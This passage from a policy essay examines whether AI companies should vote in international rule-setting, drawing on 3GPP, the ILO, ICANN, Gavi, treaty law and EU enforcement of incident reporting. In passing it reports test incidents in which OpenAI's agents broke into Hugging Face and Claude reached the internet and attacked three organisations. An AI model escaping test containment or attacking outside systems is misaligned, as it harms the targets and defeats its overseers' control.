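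### Company votes on mobile standards

Companies have a longer record of voting in telecommunications. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), whose members are mainly companies, writes the technical rules for mobile networks, including 5G. Governments have little formal presence in such bodies. Rühlig (2023), in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China*, puts commercial organisations at 93.6% of the participants in industry consortia that write information technology standards, and government agencies at 0.2%.

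The best-known vote there concerned error correction, which lets a phone repair data that arrives damaged. In 2016 Huawei backed a method called polar codes, while Qualcomm and others backed an older one, LDPC. The Chinese computer maker Lenovo supported LDPC at meetings in Gothenburg and Lisbon. China Policy's *global 5G standards* cites a Lenovo vice-president as saying that many other Chinese firms did too. The members adopted LDPC for large blocks of data. Lenovo then talked to Huawei and supported polar codes at the next meeting, in Nevada. The final standard used both methods.

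When the story of Lenovo's vote for a foreign proposal spread in China in 2018, the company faced what a speaker quoted by Defense One (2021) called an "epic backlash". Its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, wrote that Chinese companies should be united. Defense One reports that Lenovo changed its vote after the backlash, but by Lenovo's own dates it did so more than a year earlier, so the backlash can't have caused the change. The backlash may well have affected later votes, since every Chinese delegate now knew that voting for a foreign proposal could provoke public anger.

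*How China became the standard maker* (Lott, 2022) cites claims that Chinese authorities ask delegates for smartphone pictures as proof of how they voted. If these claims are true, the secret ballots that 3GPP uses to elect working group chairs give those delegates little protection.

The figures on Chinese influence are less dramatic than these stories:

- Votes. CircleID (2018) quotes a Chinese trade outlet that put China's share of 3GPP voting power at more than 23%. A proposal there needs 71%, so a bloc must have about 29% to stop one. The Chinese companies would have fallen short even if they had all voted together.
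- Proposals. By 2019 Huawei had submitted 19,473 contributions on 5G and Ericsson, its Swedish rival, 15,072. The members approved 30% of Huawei's and 34% of Ericsson's, according to ITIF's *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), by a Washington think tank. Huawei still ended up with more approved contributions, about 5,800 to 5,100, because it had submitted so many.
- Chairs. SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, found that China's share of 3GPP's chairs and vice-chairs rose from 19% in 2017 to 36% in 2021. But *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) compared working-group chairs with attendance, and found that Chinese participants held a smaller share of the chairs than of the seats in the room.

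None of this measures how often Chinese companies voted together. There are few votes to study, because 3GPP works mostly by consensus. ITIF counted only five technical votes in two years, one of which was cancelled. A government that coordinates its companies before a meeting may get its way without a vote.

American companies that compete with Huawei were not especially alarmed. When the US government asked for comments on China's role in standards bodies, fifteen private organisations replied, most of them industry associations. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) found that most did not think China was breaking or manipulating the rules, though they worried about how it was mobilising its companies. ITIF thought that open conflicts like the one involving Lenovo were relatively rare, and that the Lenovo conflict had damaged Huawei's reputation.

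China isn't the only country with an interest in both the government's seat and the company's. *Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G* examined 3GPP's work on letting police intercept calls and data.

*Interrogating the standardisation of surveillance in 5G amid US–China competition* (2024) found that American and European governments, but not the Chinese government, take part alongside companies in standardising surveillance in 5G, so Western states are the ones represented twice on this subject.

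The telecommunications record suggests that companies usually vote for their own technology and customers, but vote as a national bloc when their government or public treats the vote as a test of loyalty. AI rules would probably produce more such tests than error correction did. A bloc would also be more dangerous in the imagined council than in 3GPP. Under the 71% rule, the American side's twelve votes out of forty could block anything, because the other 28 make up only 70%.

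### States without a frontier company

A state such as Kenya loses influence in two ways when companies join the imagined council. Its share of the votes falls from 5% to 2.5%, and it has no company of its own among the twenty new members to speak for it. If states and companies sit in separate chambers, Kenya keeps its 5% in the states' chamber but has no company in the other, which can block measures Kenya has helped to pass.

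3GPP shows how unevenly a company-based forum can represent different regions. Of the 710 members that ITIF counted in 2021, two came from Africa, which has more than a quarter of the UN's member states. The cost of attending is part of the reason. ITIF cites an estimate of $300,000 a year to send one engineer to the meetings, and a member that misses too many of them loses its vote.

Equal votes for states don't fully protect the weaker ones either. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* warns that bodies with one vote per country are prone to "packing the vote", where stronger participants lobby countries with little stake in the technology for their support. Even so, such a body can resist a national champion. In 2019 Huawei led a push for a new internet protocol at the International Telecommunication Union, where each country has one vote, according to Clingendael. The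 proposal stalled because of political resistance and a lack of technical detail.

### Interests that cross borders

Defenders of company seats can reply that a company doesn't simply represent its home government's interests. Microsoft has customers, staff and data centres in dozens of countries, and a rule that suits the US government may hurt its business in Germany. When the US government cut foreigners off from Fable 5, Anthropic wanted to restore their access, so on that question Anthropic's vote would have served Danish users better than the US government's vote.

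This is a good answer to the charge that companies always vote with their home state. But Anthropic would have sided with the Danes only because their interests happened to coincide, and the Danes could not have removed its delegate if those interests had diverged.

The reply also creates a different problem, because companies that don't vote with their governments may vote with each other. All twenty would probably agree on limiting their legal liability, for example, and their half of the votes in the council of forty is enough to block any proposal that needs a majority. Greater independence from home states therefore makes double representation less of a concern but increases the risk that the companies capture the council.

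### Caps and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit how many company votes can come from one home state. With a limit of two, the American side would have three of the imagined council's 30 votes, or 10%. With a limit of one, it would have two of 26, or about 8%.

3GPP already caps voting members, though by corporate group instead of by country. Its *Elections and Technical Votes* limits each group to sixteen voting members in a ballot, and no more than eight of those can belong to the same regional partner organisation. The rules also normally keep a working group's chair and vice-chair from coming from the same region or company.

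A national cap would need a clear definition of nationality. According to ITIF, American companies had forty memberships in 3GPP through its European partner, and Chinese companies had ten. An AI developer could similarly register a subsidiary in Ireland and claim an Irish vote, unless the cap counted subsidiaries under their parent company's nationality.

Somebody would also have to choose which two of the eleven American companies got the votes. If the US government chose, it would presumably pick the two most likely to agree with it, so the cap would leave fewer American votes but let the government rely on them more. It would be better to let the companies elect their delegates.

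A forum could also refuse company seats to state-controlled bodies, which would exclude the Technology Innovation Institute and perhaps G42. Or it could require support from companies based in at least three countries before the company chamber approves anything. That would stop the American companies from passing a proposal alone, but not from blocking one.

Even under the strictest cap, which allows one company vote per home state, France would have two votes and Kenya would have one. The two states would regain equal weight only if companies could speak and sign but not vote.

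## Can international law bind companies directly?

Giving companies seats in international rule-setting would be easier to justify if international rules couldn't reach them any other way. Many people in the debate want some version of a rule that requires a developer to report a serious incident to a public authority within 72 hours of learning about it. If states can impose that duty on OpenAI whether or not it agrees, the rule doesn't depend on OpenAI's signature, though the signature may still be useful.

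The drafters would have to decide when the 72 hours begin. In the Hugging Face case, a report on 21 July 2026, the day of OpenAI's announcement, would have been on time counting from when the company traced the breach to its own tests, but about two months late counting from the first irregular activity in May. The drafters would also have to define an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. That definition would cover an escape that the developer stopped before it caused harm.

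### What legal personality means

*International legal personality* is the capacity to hold rights and duties directly under international law. The leading case on it arose after gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN, which is not a state, could claim compensation from the state responsible.

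The UN Charter did not settle whether the UN could bring international claims itself. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice inferred from the organisation's tasks that its members had given it this capacity. The UN sent people on dangerous missions and had to protect them, which it could not do effectively if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together on every claim. The judges added that the subjects of a legal system need not all be alike. A state has every right and duty that international law recognises, whereas the UN has those that its purposes and functions require.

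International legal personality comes in degrees, and states confer it for a purpose. They could give OpenAI a single international duty, to report incidents within 72 hours, without giving it a state's other rights and duties. But the International Court of Justice's 1949 Reparation for Injuries opinion doesn't support a company's claim to personality based on its power. The judges looked at the tasks states had given the UN, and states have given OpenAI none.

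### Why companies have more rights than duties

Companies already have some international rights. Thousands of investment treaties protect foreign investors, and most let a company take a government to an international tribunal if, for example, the government seizes its property or treats it unfairly. Investors have brought more than 1,300 known cases. Philip Morris sued Uruguay over health warnings on cigarette packets and lost in 2016, after six years. An AI developer with a data centre abroad could bring a similar claim against a strict reporting rule, but it would probably lose too.

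The same treaties impose few duties on the investor. States wrote them to attract foreign capital, so they mainly contain promises by host governments. Governments also assumed their own laws would deal with companies' conduct, and the countries most investors came from had little wish to expose them to claims abroad. Tribunals have only begun to look for duties on investors. In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), the arbitrators accepted that a company could have an international duty not to destroy human rights, but found that a Spanish water company had no international duty to supply water to the people of Buenos Aires.

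UN members spent years negotiating a code of conduct for multinational companies and gave up in 1992. A later draft would have imposed human rights duties directly on companies, but in 2004 the UN Commission on Human Rights declared that it had no legal standing. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, then wrote the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The word "responsibility" was chosen to describe what society expects of companies without creating a new legal duty. A developer that follows the principles would look for harm its agents might do and address it, but the principles don't allow anyone to fine a developer for reporting late.

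In June 2014 the UN Human Rights Council voted to start negotiating a binding treaty on business and human rights, by 20 votes to 14 with 13 abstentions. The United States and the EU members of the Council voted against. A working group has met every year since 2015, but states still had not agreed on a text at its eleventh session, in October 2025. Recent drafts would require states to regulate companies and open their courts to victims. They would not place duties on companies directly, so even if the talks succeed, a reporting rule for AI companies would still need national laws.

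UN texts on AI place even weaker demands on companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* describes the General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024. The resolution "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws", which companies already have to obey.

### For and against full personality

Some lawyers would give companies broad duties under international law. Andrew Clapham argued in *Human Rights Obligations of Non-State Actors* (2006) that companies can already have human rights obligations, to the extent of their capacity. Such duties are attractive where a company's home state won't act and its host state can't. A company that can sue a government before an international tribunal also has a weak case for saying that international law applies only to states.

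Opponents of binding companies directly fear that companies would gain rights along with duties, including a right to help make the law. Only the practice of states now shapes customary international law, but if companies became full subjects of the law, they could argue that their practice should count too. For example, if every large developer reported incidents only after the press had found out, an industry lawyer might cite that habit as evidence of what the law requires. Governments might also use companies' new duties as an excuse not to regulate them.

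The fear that binding companies would entitle them to help make international law is reasonable if they gain full legal personality, but much less so if they take on a single duty. At Nuremberg in 1946, judges convicted individuals of crimes under international law, and nobody thought this gave the defendants a right to help make treaties. José Alvarez, in *Are Corporations "Subjects" of International Law?* (2011), thinks lawyers should spend less time on whether companies count as "subjects" and more on which rules apply to them. That seems right for incident reporting, where the practical question is which legal route would impose the duty on the developer.

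### A treaty that states turn into national law

International law usually binds companies through a treaty that requires each state to pass a law. The Council of Europe's AI convention of 2024 is the nearest existing model. It has no 72-hour rule, so states would have to add one.

The Council of Europe's framework convention on artificial intelligence and human rights covers public authorities and private actors working for them. For other private actors, Article 3 lets each state either apply the convention's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* records that Norway chose to apply the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. A Norwegian and a Ukrainian developer could therefore face different rules under the same treaty.

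Only a national regulator could enforce the reporting rule against a developer. If a government failed to pass the law, other states could complain, but the convention provides no court to hear their case. Once the law exists, a regulator can act within days of a missed deadline, and New York is about to enforce a 72-hour rule without any treaty. Getting a law in place through a treaty takes much longer. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the drafting took two years and involved 46 member states, the European Union and 11 other states, including the United States. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026, 20 months after signing it (Council of Europe, 2026).

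This route fails if a company's home state does not ratify the convention. The United States signed it in 2024, but signing does not oblige the country to pass a law, and the Trump administration's hostility to global rules makes ratification unlikely. The convention also largely exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI would presumably argue that the July tests fell within this exemption.

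### A treaty that makes the company liable

A treaty can also make a company liable for damage. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of oil. Two years later, states agreed on a convention that made shipowners liable for oil pollution, and they updated it in 1992. Owners must pay even if they are not at fault, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. An owner carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. States that have joined must require this insurance of every such ship that enters their ports, so an owner who registers a ship in a country that hasn't joined can avoid the requirement only by keeping the ship out of those ports.

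An AI treaty could borrow this design and add an incentive to report. Developers would pay for damage their agents caused, up to a limit, but a developer that reported an attack more than 72 hours after discovering it would lose the limit. The oil convention already removes its limit for owners who cause damage intentionally or recklessly. Insurers would probably insist that developers report on time.

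Victims enforce this kind of treaty in national courts, which can take a long time. The tanker *Erika* sank off Brittany in December 1999, and the French case against the oil company Total and others did not end until 2012, although an international fund financed by oil importers had paid many victims much earlier. The approach also works only if someone can prove damage. If OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and changed nothing, reporting it late might have cost the company very little.

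The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would let an international court prosecute companies for crimes such as corruption and trafficking in hazardous waste. One provision, well suited to AI developers, treats a company as knowing something even if the information is divided among its staff. A developer could not plead ignorance just because one team had seen strange log entries and another had seen stolen passwords. The protocol needs fifteen ratifications to take effect and has far fewer. There is a precedent for prosecuting a company, however. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon, which the UN had helped to set up, convicted a newspaper company of contempt and fined it €6,000.

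### A contract with an international body

To explore for minerals on the deep seabed beyond national waters, a company needs a sponsoring state and a contract with the International Seabed Authority, an organisation of states created by the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Under the Authority's rules, a contractor must promptly report any incident that causes or threatens serious harm to the marine environment, a duty much like the one on AI incidents. The Authority can fine a contractor, order it to stop work or end its contract, and either side can take a dispute to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea.

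In 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber advised on what a state owes when it sponsors a company's seabed mining. The state must do its best to make the company comply, but it doesn't have to guarantee that the company will. It must have suitable laws and enforce them, and a contract with the company isn't enough. If the state has done all this and the company still causes damage, the state isn't liable, and a victim can recover only what the company is able to pay. The judges applied the same standard to rich and poor states, because otherwise companies would look for the state with the weakest rules.

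An AI developer, sponsored by its home state, might sign a contract with an international safety body. The contract would contain the 72-hour rule and could allow the body to suspend a developer within days of a late report. International organisations do make agreements with technology companies. The Council of Europe (2026) and Microsoft, for instance, have signed a framework for cooperation on human rights and AI, though cooperation is much easier to agree on than a penalty.

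The Authority has power over companies because they need its permission to mine. An AI safety body would need to control something developers want as much, such as a certificate that large markets required before they admitted a model. Even the Authority's power is limited, because companies can seek permission elsewhere. In April 2025 The Metals Company, whose subsidiaries had explored under contracts with the Authority, applied for permission to mine from the United States, which has never joined the Convention. A developer unhappy with its contract could likewise turn to a government that would let it operate without one.

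### A private agreement with arbitration

The Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, many of whom had been making clothes for Western brands. Within weeks, brands and two global trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined. They agreed to accept independent inspections, help make repairs affordable, and enter binding arbitration if the unions accused them of breaking the agreement. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitration award under a 1958 convention, so if a brand had refused to pay, the unions could have taken it to court in its home country.

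The unions brought two cases in 2016, claiming that brands had not done enough to get their suppliers' factories repaired. Both brands settled, in December 2017 and January 2018. The second paid $2.3 million, including $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories. The arbitrators never ruled on whether the brands had broken their promises, but it seems unlikely that either would have paid without the threat of a ruling.

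Frontier developers could sign a similar agreement with each other, with large customers such as hospitals and banks, and with safety organisations. It might set a fixed payment for each day that a report was late, so the parties would not have to argue about damage. Any signatory could bring a case. The Bangladesh cases took more than a year, but a new agreement could provide for emergency arbitrators, who can issue an order within a few weeks.

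No government has to approve a private agreement to report AI incidents, which makes it attractive when governments are deadlocked. But it doesn't bind a company that refuses to sign. Walmart and Gap stayed out of the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety and set up a scheme with weaker legal obligations. Unreported AI incidents would also be harder for other signatories to detect than the cracked walls that the Accord's inspectors could see. And a private agreement can't override a company's home state. If the US government ordered Anthropic to keep an incident secret for security reasons, Anthropic would obey, and an arbitrator might well excuse it.

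### A large market that regulates its sellers

The European Union's AI Act directly binds any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a reporting form, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

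The code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on how serious it is, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the 72-hour rule would be stricter than the code for an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI in late 2025, a few months after most of them had signed the code. China's 2023 rules also require providers of generative AI operating there to report unlawful content and misuse to the authorities, though these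 rules are more about controlling information than preventing catastrophes.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* sets out. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to a company that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. A developer that has kept quiet about an incident therefore risks a fine if it stays silent when the Commission asks about it. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The company can then go to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

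The July break-in is the first real test. Anthropic was involved that summer as well as OpenAI, and disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests went out in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by early December the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. So the Commission may take about half a year just to open a case, and a fine would come much later.

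It might also lose, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If those lawyers are right, the EU can regulate what a developer sells in Europe but not what its unreleased models do to a European company from a test computer in California. A developer could also leave the EU market, though it would lose a lot of revenue to avoid a minor paperwork requirement.

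### National courts and broken promises

Courts in a company's home state sometimes apply international norms to it even without a treaty. Eritrean workers sued the Canadian mining company Nevsun in 2014, alleging that contractors had forced them to work at a mine Nevsun partly owned. Nevsun argued that customary international law doesn't apply to companies. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), Canada's Supreme Court refused, five to four, to dismiss the claims on that ground. The majority held only that the workers might have a case, and Nevsun settled later that year, before trial. American courts are less open to such claims. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that foreign companies can't be defendants under the statute that foreign victims had mostly relied on.

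This route suits old and widely accepted norms, such as the ban on slavery. No customary rule requires anyone to report an AI incident within 72 hours, and one could take decades to form. If an unreported incident contributed to something as grave as forced labour, victims could sue over the harm but not over the missed deadline.

Consumer law is quicker and can make a voluntary promise enforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives its customers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the inquiry began in the summer and that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic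 executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

If OpenAI told its customers that it reported every serious incident within 72 hours, and then took two weeks, the FTC could argue that the statement was deceptive and that customers had relied on it. A first case usually ends in an order to behave differently, and the large penalties come if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted an order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The FTC could use the Seoul and Paris texts in a similar way, but their wording is so hedged that deception would be hard to prove. A company can also protect itself by promising less.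 And because the FTC is an agency of OpenAI's home state, a foreign government that relied on the company's promise could only ask the FTC to act.

### Does a company have to agree?

| Route | Who enforces, and against whom | Speed after a missed deadline | Main weakness | Must the company agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty and national law | National regulators, against developers within their reach | Days or weeks, once the law exists | The home state may stay out | No |
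| Liability treaty | Victims, against the developer or its insurer | Often years | A late report may cause no provable damage | No |
| Contract with an international body | The body, against the developer | Days, if the contract allows suspension | The body needs something to withhold | Yes |
| Private agreement | Other signatories, against the developer | Weeks for an emergency order; a year or more for a full case | Companies can refuse to sign | Yes |
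| Market regulation | European Commission, against developers that sell in the EU | Months to open a case, longer to fine | Testing may be exempt | No |
| International norms in national courts | Victims, against companies within the court's reach | Years | No norm on reporting incidents yet | No |
| Consumer law | FTC, against companies that mislead customers | Months or years | The company can promise less | Only to make the promise |

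Rules can bind companies without giving them a vote. The oil convention binds shipowners, who didn't vote on it, and the EU can fine Meta under the AI Act even though Meta refused to sign the code. Having a vote doesn't necessarily bring duties either, since employers' delegates vote on International Labour Organization conventions that bind only the states that ratify them.

A rule may require a company's consent even if the company did not help write it. States write the Seabed Authority's rules, and a mining company can accept them or stay out. The brands in Bangladesh negotiated their agreement with trade unions, but no government gave them a role in making public law. A company whose signature is essential will bargain over the wording, so it may gain some of a drafter's influence without a formal seat. How much influence it gains depends on what it would lose by refusing to sign.

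Binding a developer is hardest when its home state won't legislate and its most dangerous models are never sold abroad. The EU's power over such a developer is doubtful, and a treaty that its home state hasn't joined does little. A contract or private agreement, which the company must sign, may then be the only way to create a binding duty to report. Several of the leading American developers could be in this position if they keep their best models for internal use. This is a good reason to let them sign such agreements, and perhaps negotiate the terms of their own reporting, but not to give them a vote on what other companies must report. Their signatures would be largely unnecessary if Congress passed a 72-hour reporting rule that covered internal models.

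## Designs for forums in which companies take part

A frontier developer may have to sign a contract before an international testing rule can bind it, and it will want some say in the terms. Voting rights only partly determine how much say it gets. A company can do very well without a vote if the forum keeps its drafts secret, and it may gain little from having one if its delegate has to leave the room whenever its own products come up. The table lists ten choices that the founders of a forum would face.

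| Choice | More influence for companies | Less influence for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or vote | Companies vote | Companies speak, or only answer questions |
| Chambers | A company chamber can veto | One chamber, where states hold most votes |
| Selection of delegates | Each company sends its own | A wider business group elects them |
| Entry criteria | Any company that pays a fee | Only companies that meet published safety duties |
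| Caps | None | Limits per home state or corporate group |
| Recusal | Delegates judge their own conflicts | The chair can exclude a delegate from an item |
| Disclosure of interests | None | A public register of investments, clients and meetings with officials |
| Drafts | Only members see them | The forum publishes each draft and names whoever asked for each change |
| Funding | Everyone pays their own way | A levy on companies pays for poorer states and civil society |
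| Expiry of seats | Permanent seats | Seats lapse after a few years |

Publishing drafts probably brings the most benefit for the effort, because it is so easy to do. If France had published the drafts of the 2026 Paris Call, the public would know who softened the clause on outside evaluation.

Other design choices involve trade-offs. Strict entry criteria keep out careless developers, the ones a safety rule most needs to reach. Paying for campaign groups to attend helps balance the companies' influence but can annoy small states. Daugirdas recalls that developing countries once complained that some campaign groups, especially those from rich countries, had a stronger voice at the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund than the developing countries themselves. Setting an expiry date for seats matters more in AI than in most industries. A forum that granted permanent seats in 2023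 might well have given one to Inflection AI, which soon lost most of its staff.

### Employers' votes at the International Labour Organization

Business has voted on labour treaties for more than a century. The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) gives each member state four delegates to the annual conference: two for the government, one for employers and one for workers. Each delegate votes individually, and a convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast to be adopted.

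At the International Labour Conference, governments nominate all four of their country's delegates but must agree the employers' and workers' delegates with the country's most representative organisations. The conference can reject a delegate whom a government chose improperly. If a state sends an employers' delegate but no workers' delegate, the employers' delegate may speak but not vote. An AI forum could copy this rule and suspend a company's vote unless someone is present to represent the people its models affect.

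Employers hold a quarter of the votes, which isn't enough to block a convention. If everyone votes, they need just over one in six government delegates to join them in voting against it. Governments can't adopt a convention alone, because they hold only half the votes.

In June 2026 the conference adopted Convention No. 193, which regulates pay and the use of algorithms for people who find work through taxi, delivery and similar apps. When an automated system suspends a worker or withholds payment, the worker can ask for a written explanation and a review involving a human. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that employers' representatives argued for more flexible and less prescriptive rules, and that the convention passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. The American and New Zealand governments voted against it and could account for four of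 the eight votes, so few employers can have done the same.

The employers may still have softened the text. It requires states to guarantee the minimum wage to platform workers who count as employees, but only to consider it for the rest. Many governments may also have wanted this limit, however. The conference also ran out of time to finish a companion text with detailed guidance.

Employers sometimes vote differently from their governments. When the International Labour Conference adopted a convention on workplace harassment in 2019, Malaysia's government abstained and its employers' delegate voted no, according to DW's *#MeToo treaty ratified by UN labor agency*. Employers can also disrupt the conference's work without a majority. In 2012, their dispute with workers over the right to strike stopped a conference committee from examining any country's record. The committee has since resumed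 this work and reviewed 23 cases in 2026, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026).

This design largely avoids double representation, because Kenya has as many delegates as the United States. Uber has no vote of its own, since national employers' federations usually supply the delegates. A similar AI forum would have about 190 business delegates, most of them from countries without a frontier developer. Kenya, for example, might send someone from a bank that uses AI models. That would be fairer than giving seats only to developers, but the best reason for inviting companies was their expertise, and the bank's delegate would know little more than a government official about how to test an unreleased model.

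### Companies in the ITU, governments in ICANN

Companies take a large part in the technical work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), but only states vote on its treaties. A company pays to join one of three sectors, which deal with radio, standards and development. Its engineers can then submit proposals and chair working groups.

In December 2012 states met in Dubai to revise the ITU's treaty on international telecommunications. Google campaigned against the revision, fearing that it would give governments more control over the internet. It had no vote, but the United States, Britain and dozens of other states also objected. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 did so. Google got much of what it wanted because its home state agreed with it. Keeping votes for states therefore limited the company's formal power more than its influence.

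At ICANN, a private non-profit in California that coordinates internet addresses, the board makes the decisions and governments sit on an advisory committee. Since 2016 the board has needed a 60% vote to reject the governments' consensus advice, and must then look for a solution that both sides can accept.

Amazon applied in 2012 to run web addresses ending in ".amazon". Brazil and Peru objected because the name belongs to a region they share. In 2013 the governments' committee advised ICANN to refuse, and ICANN's board did so in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel, which found in 2017 that the board should have examined the governments' reasons for itself. Amazon got the name in 2020 over the governments' objections, which had delayed it by several years.

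ICANN can work this way because it controls the central list of address endings, which every website needs. No AI company or association controls anything comparable. If developers wrote testing standards and governments only advised, a developer that disliked a standard could ignore it and still train models.

### Vaccine makers on Gavi's board

Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, has long had vaccine makers on its board. They have held two of 28 seats, one for manufacturers in rich countries and one for those in developing countries. Both members can vote, but Gavi's conflict-of-interest rules require them to recuse themselves from decisions in which their companies stand to gain.

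Gavi's minutes record industry members recusing themselves from decisions on vaccine programmes. Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières still objected in 2011 to having sellers on the board of a buyer. A member who leaves before the vote may already have heard what the buyer is willing to pay, so recusal works only if the member also stays out of the discussion and doesn't receive the papers.

The division of the industry's seats is worth copying. Manufacturers in India often sell the same vaccine for less than European and American firms do, so each industry member has a reason to correct the other. An AI forum could similarly reserve one seat for developers that keep their models' weights private and one for those that publish them, since the two would disagree about rules on open models.

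The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, gives companies even less voting power. Donors hold ten of the votes on its board, including one for the private sector, and recipient countries and civil society hold the other ten. Decisions need two-thirds of each group, so the private-sector vote alone can't block them.

### When to exclude an industry

The 2003 tobacco treaty takes the opposite approach. Article 5.3 obliges states to protect their health policies "from commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". The 2008 guidelines advise officials to meet the industry only when strictly necessary, and in public where possible.

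Excluding tobacco companies from meetings on the WHO tobacco treaty did not end their lobbying. Reuters reported in 2017, from internal documents, that Philip Morris International had run a campaign to weaken the treaty. During the 2016 conference near Delhi, its staff worked from a nearby hotel and met delegates privately. Because a rule discouraged such meetings, the company had to hide them and their exposure caused a scandal, whereas bankers meeting the Basel Committee would not have shocked anyone.

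Four features of tobacco justify treating it this way. Cigarettes kill a large share of the people who use them as intended. Tobacco control aims to shrink the market, so the industry loses sales when the policy works. Officials don't need to know how cigarettes are made to tax them. In 2006, a US federal judge found that the main companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades.

Frontier AI only partly matches this description. Most people who use a chatbot as intended come to no harm, and a developer can make money from a well-tested model. Officials need developers' knowledge to write many of the rules. Several developers have weakened their promises to pause, but no court has found that any developer committed fraud on that scale.

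Developers have a much greater conflict of interest over some rules than others. A developer can follow a testing method and still sell its model, but a pause in development or a limit on model capabilities would work only by preventing the company from doing what its investors pay for. When such restrictions are discussed, a developer is in much the same position as a cigarette maker, even if many of its staff want a slowdown. A forum could therefore admit developers to talks on how to test models but exclude them from talks on whether to stop building them.

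People who think frontier AI could well kill everyone will want stricter limits on companies' participation, because they see the product itself as the danger. But even the tobacco treaty uses the industry's knowledge, since Article 10 has governments make manufacturers disclose what is in their products and smoke.

### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

The main international forum in which AI companies already report on themselves holds no votes. The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a framework for reporting on these actions. Businesses, academics and civil society commented on the draft, and twenty organisations from ten countries tested it in 2024, according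 to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*.

By the end of November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports dated that year, including ten from France, eight from Japan and seven from the United States. The organisations that have reported include Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a private school in South Korea. When the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version in May, more than fifty organisations pledged to report. Mistral was one of them, but it had not reported by the end of November. The rules on where an organisation must be based seem to exclude Chinese developers.

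The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions", according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD can remove an organisation from its list for acting contrary to its own report, but it would have to rely on others to notice the violation.

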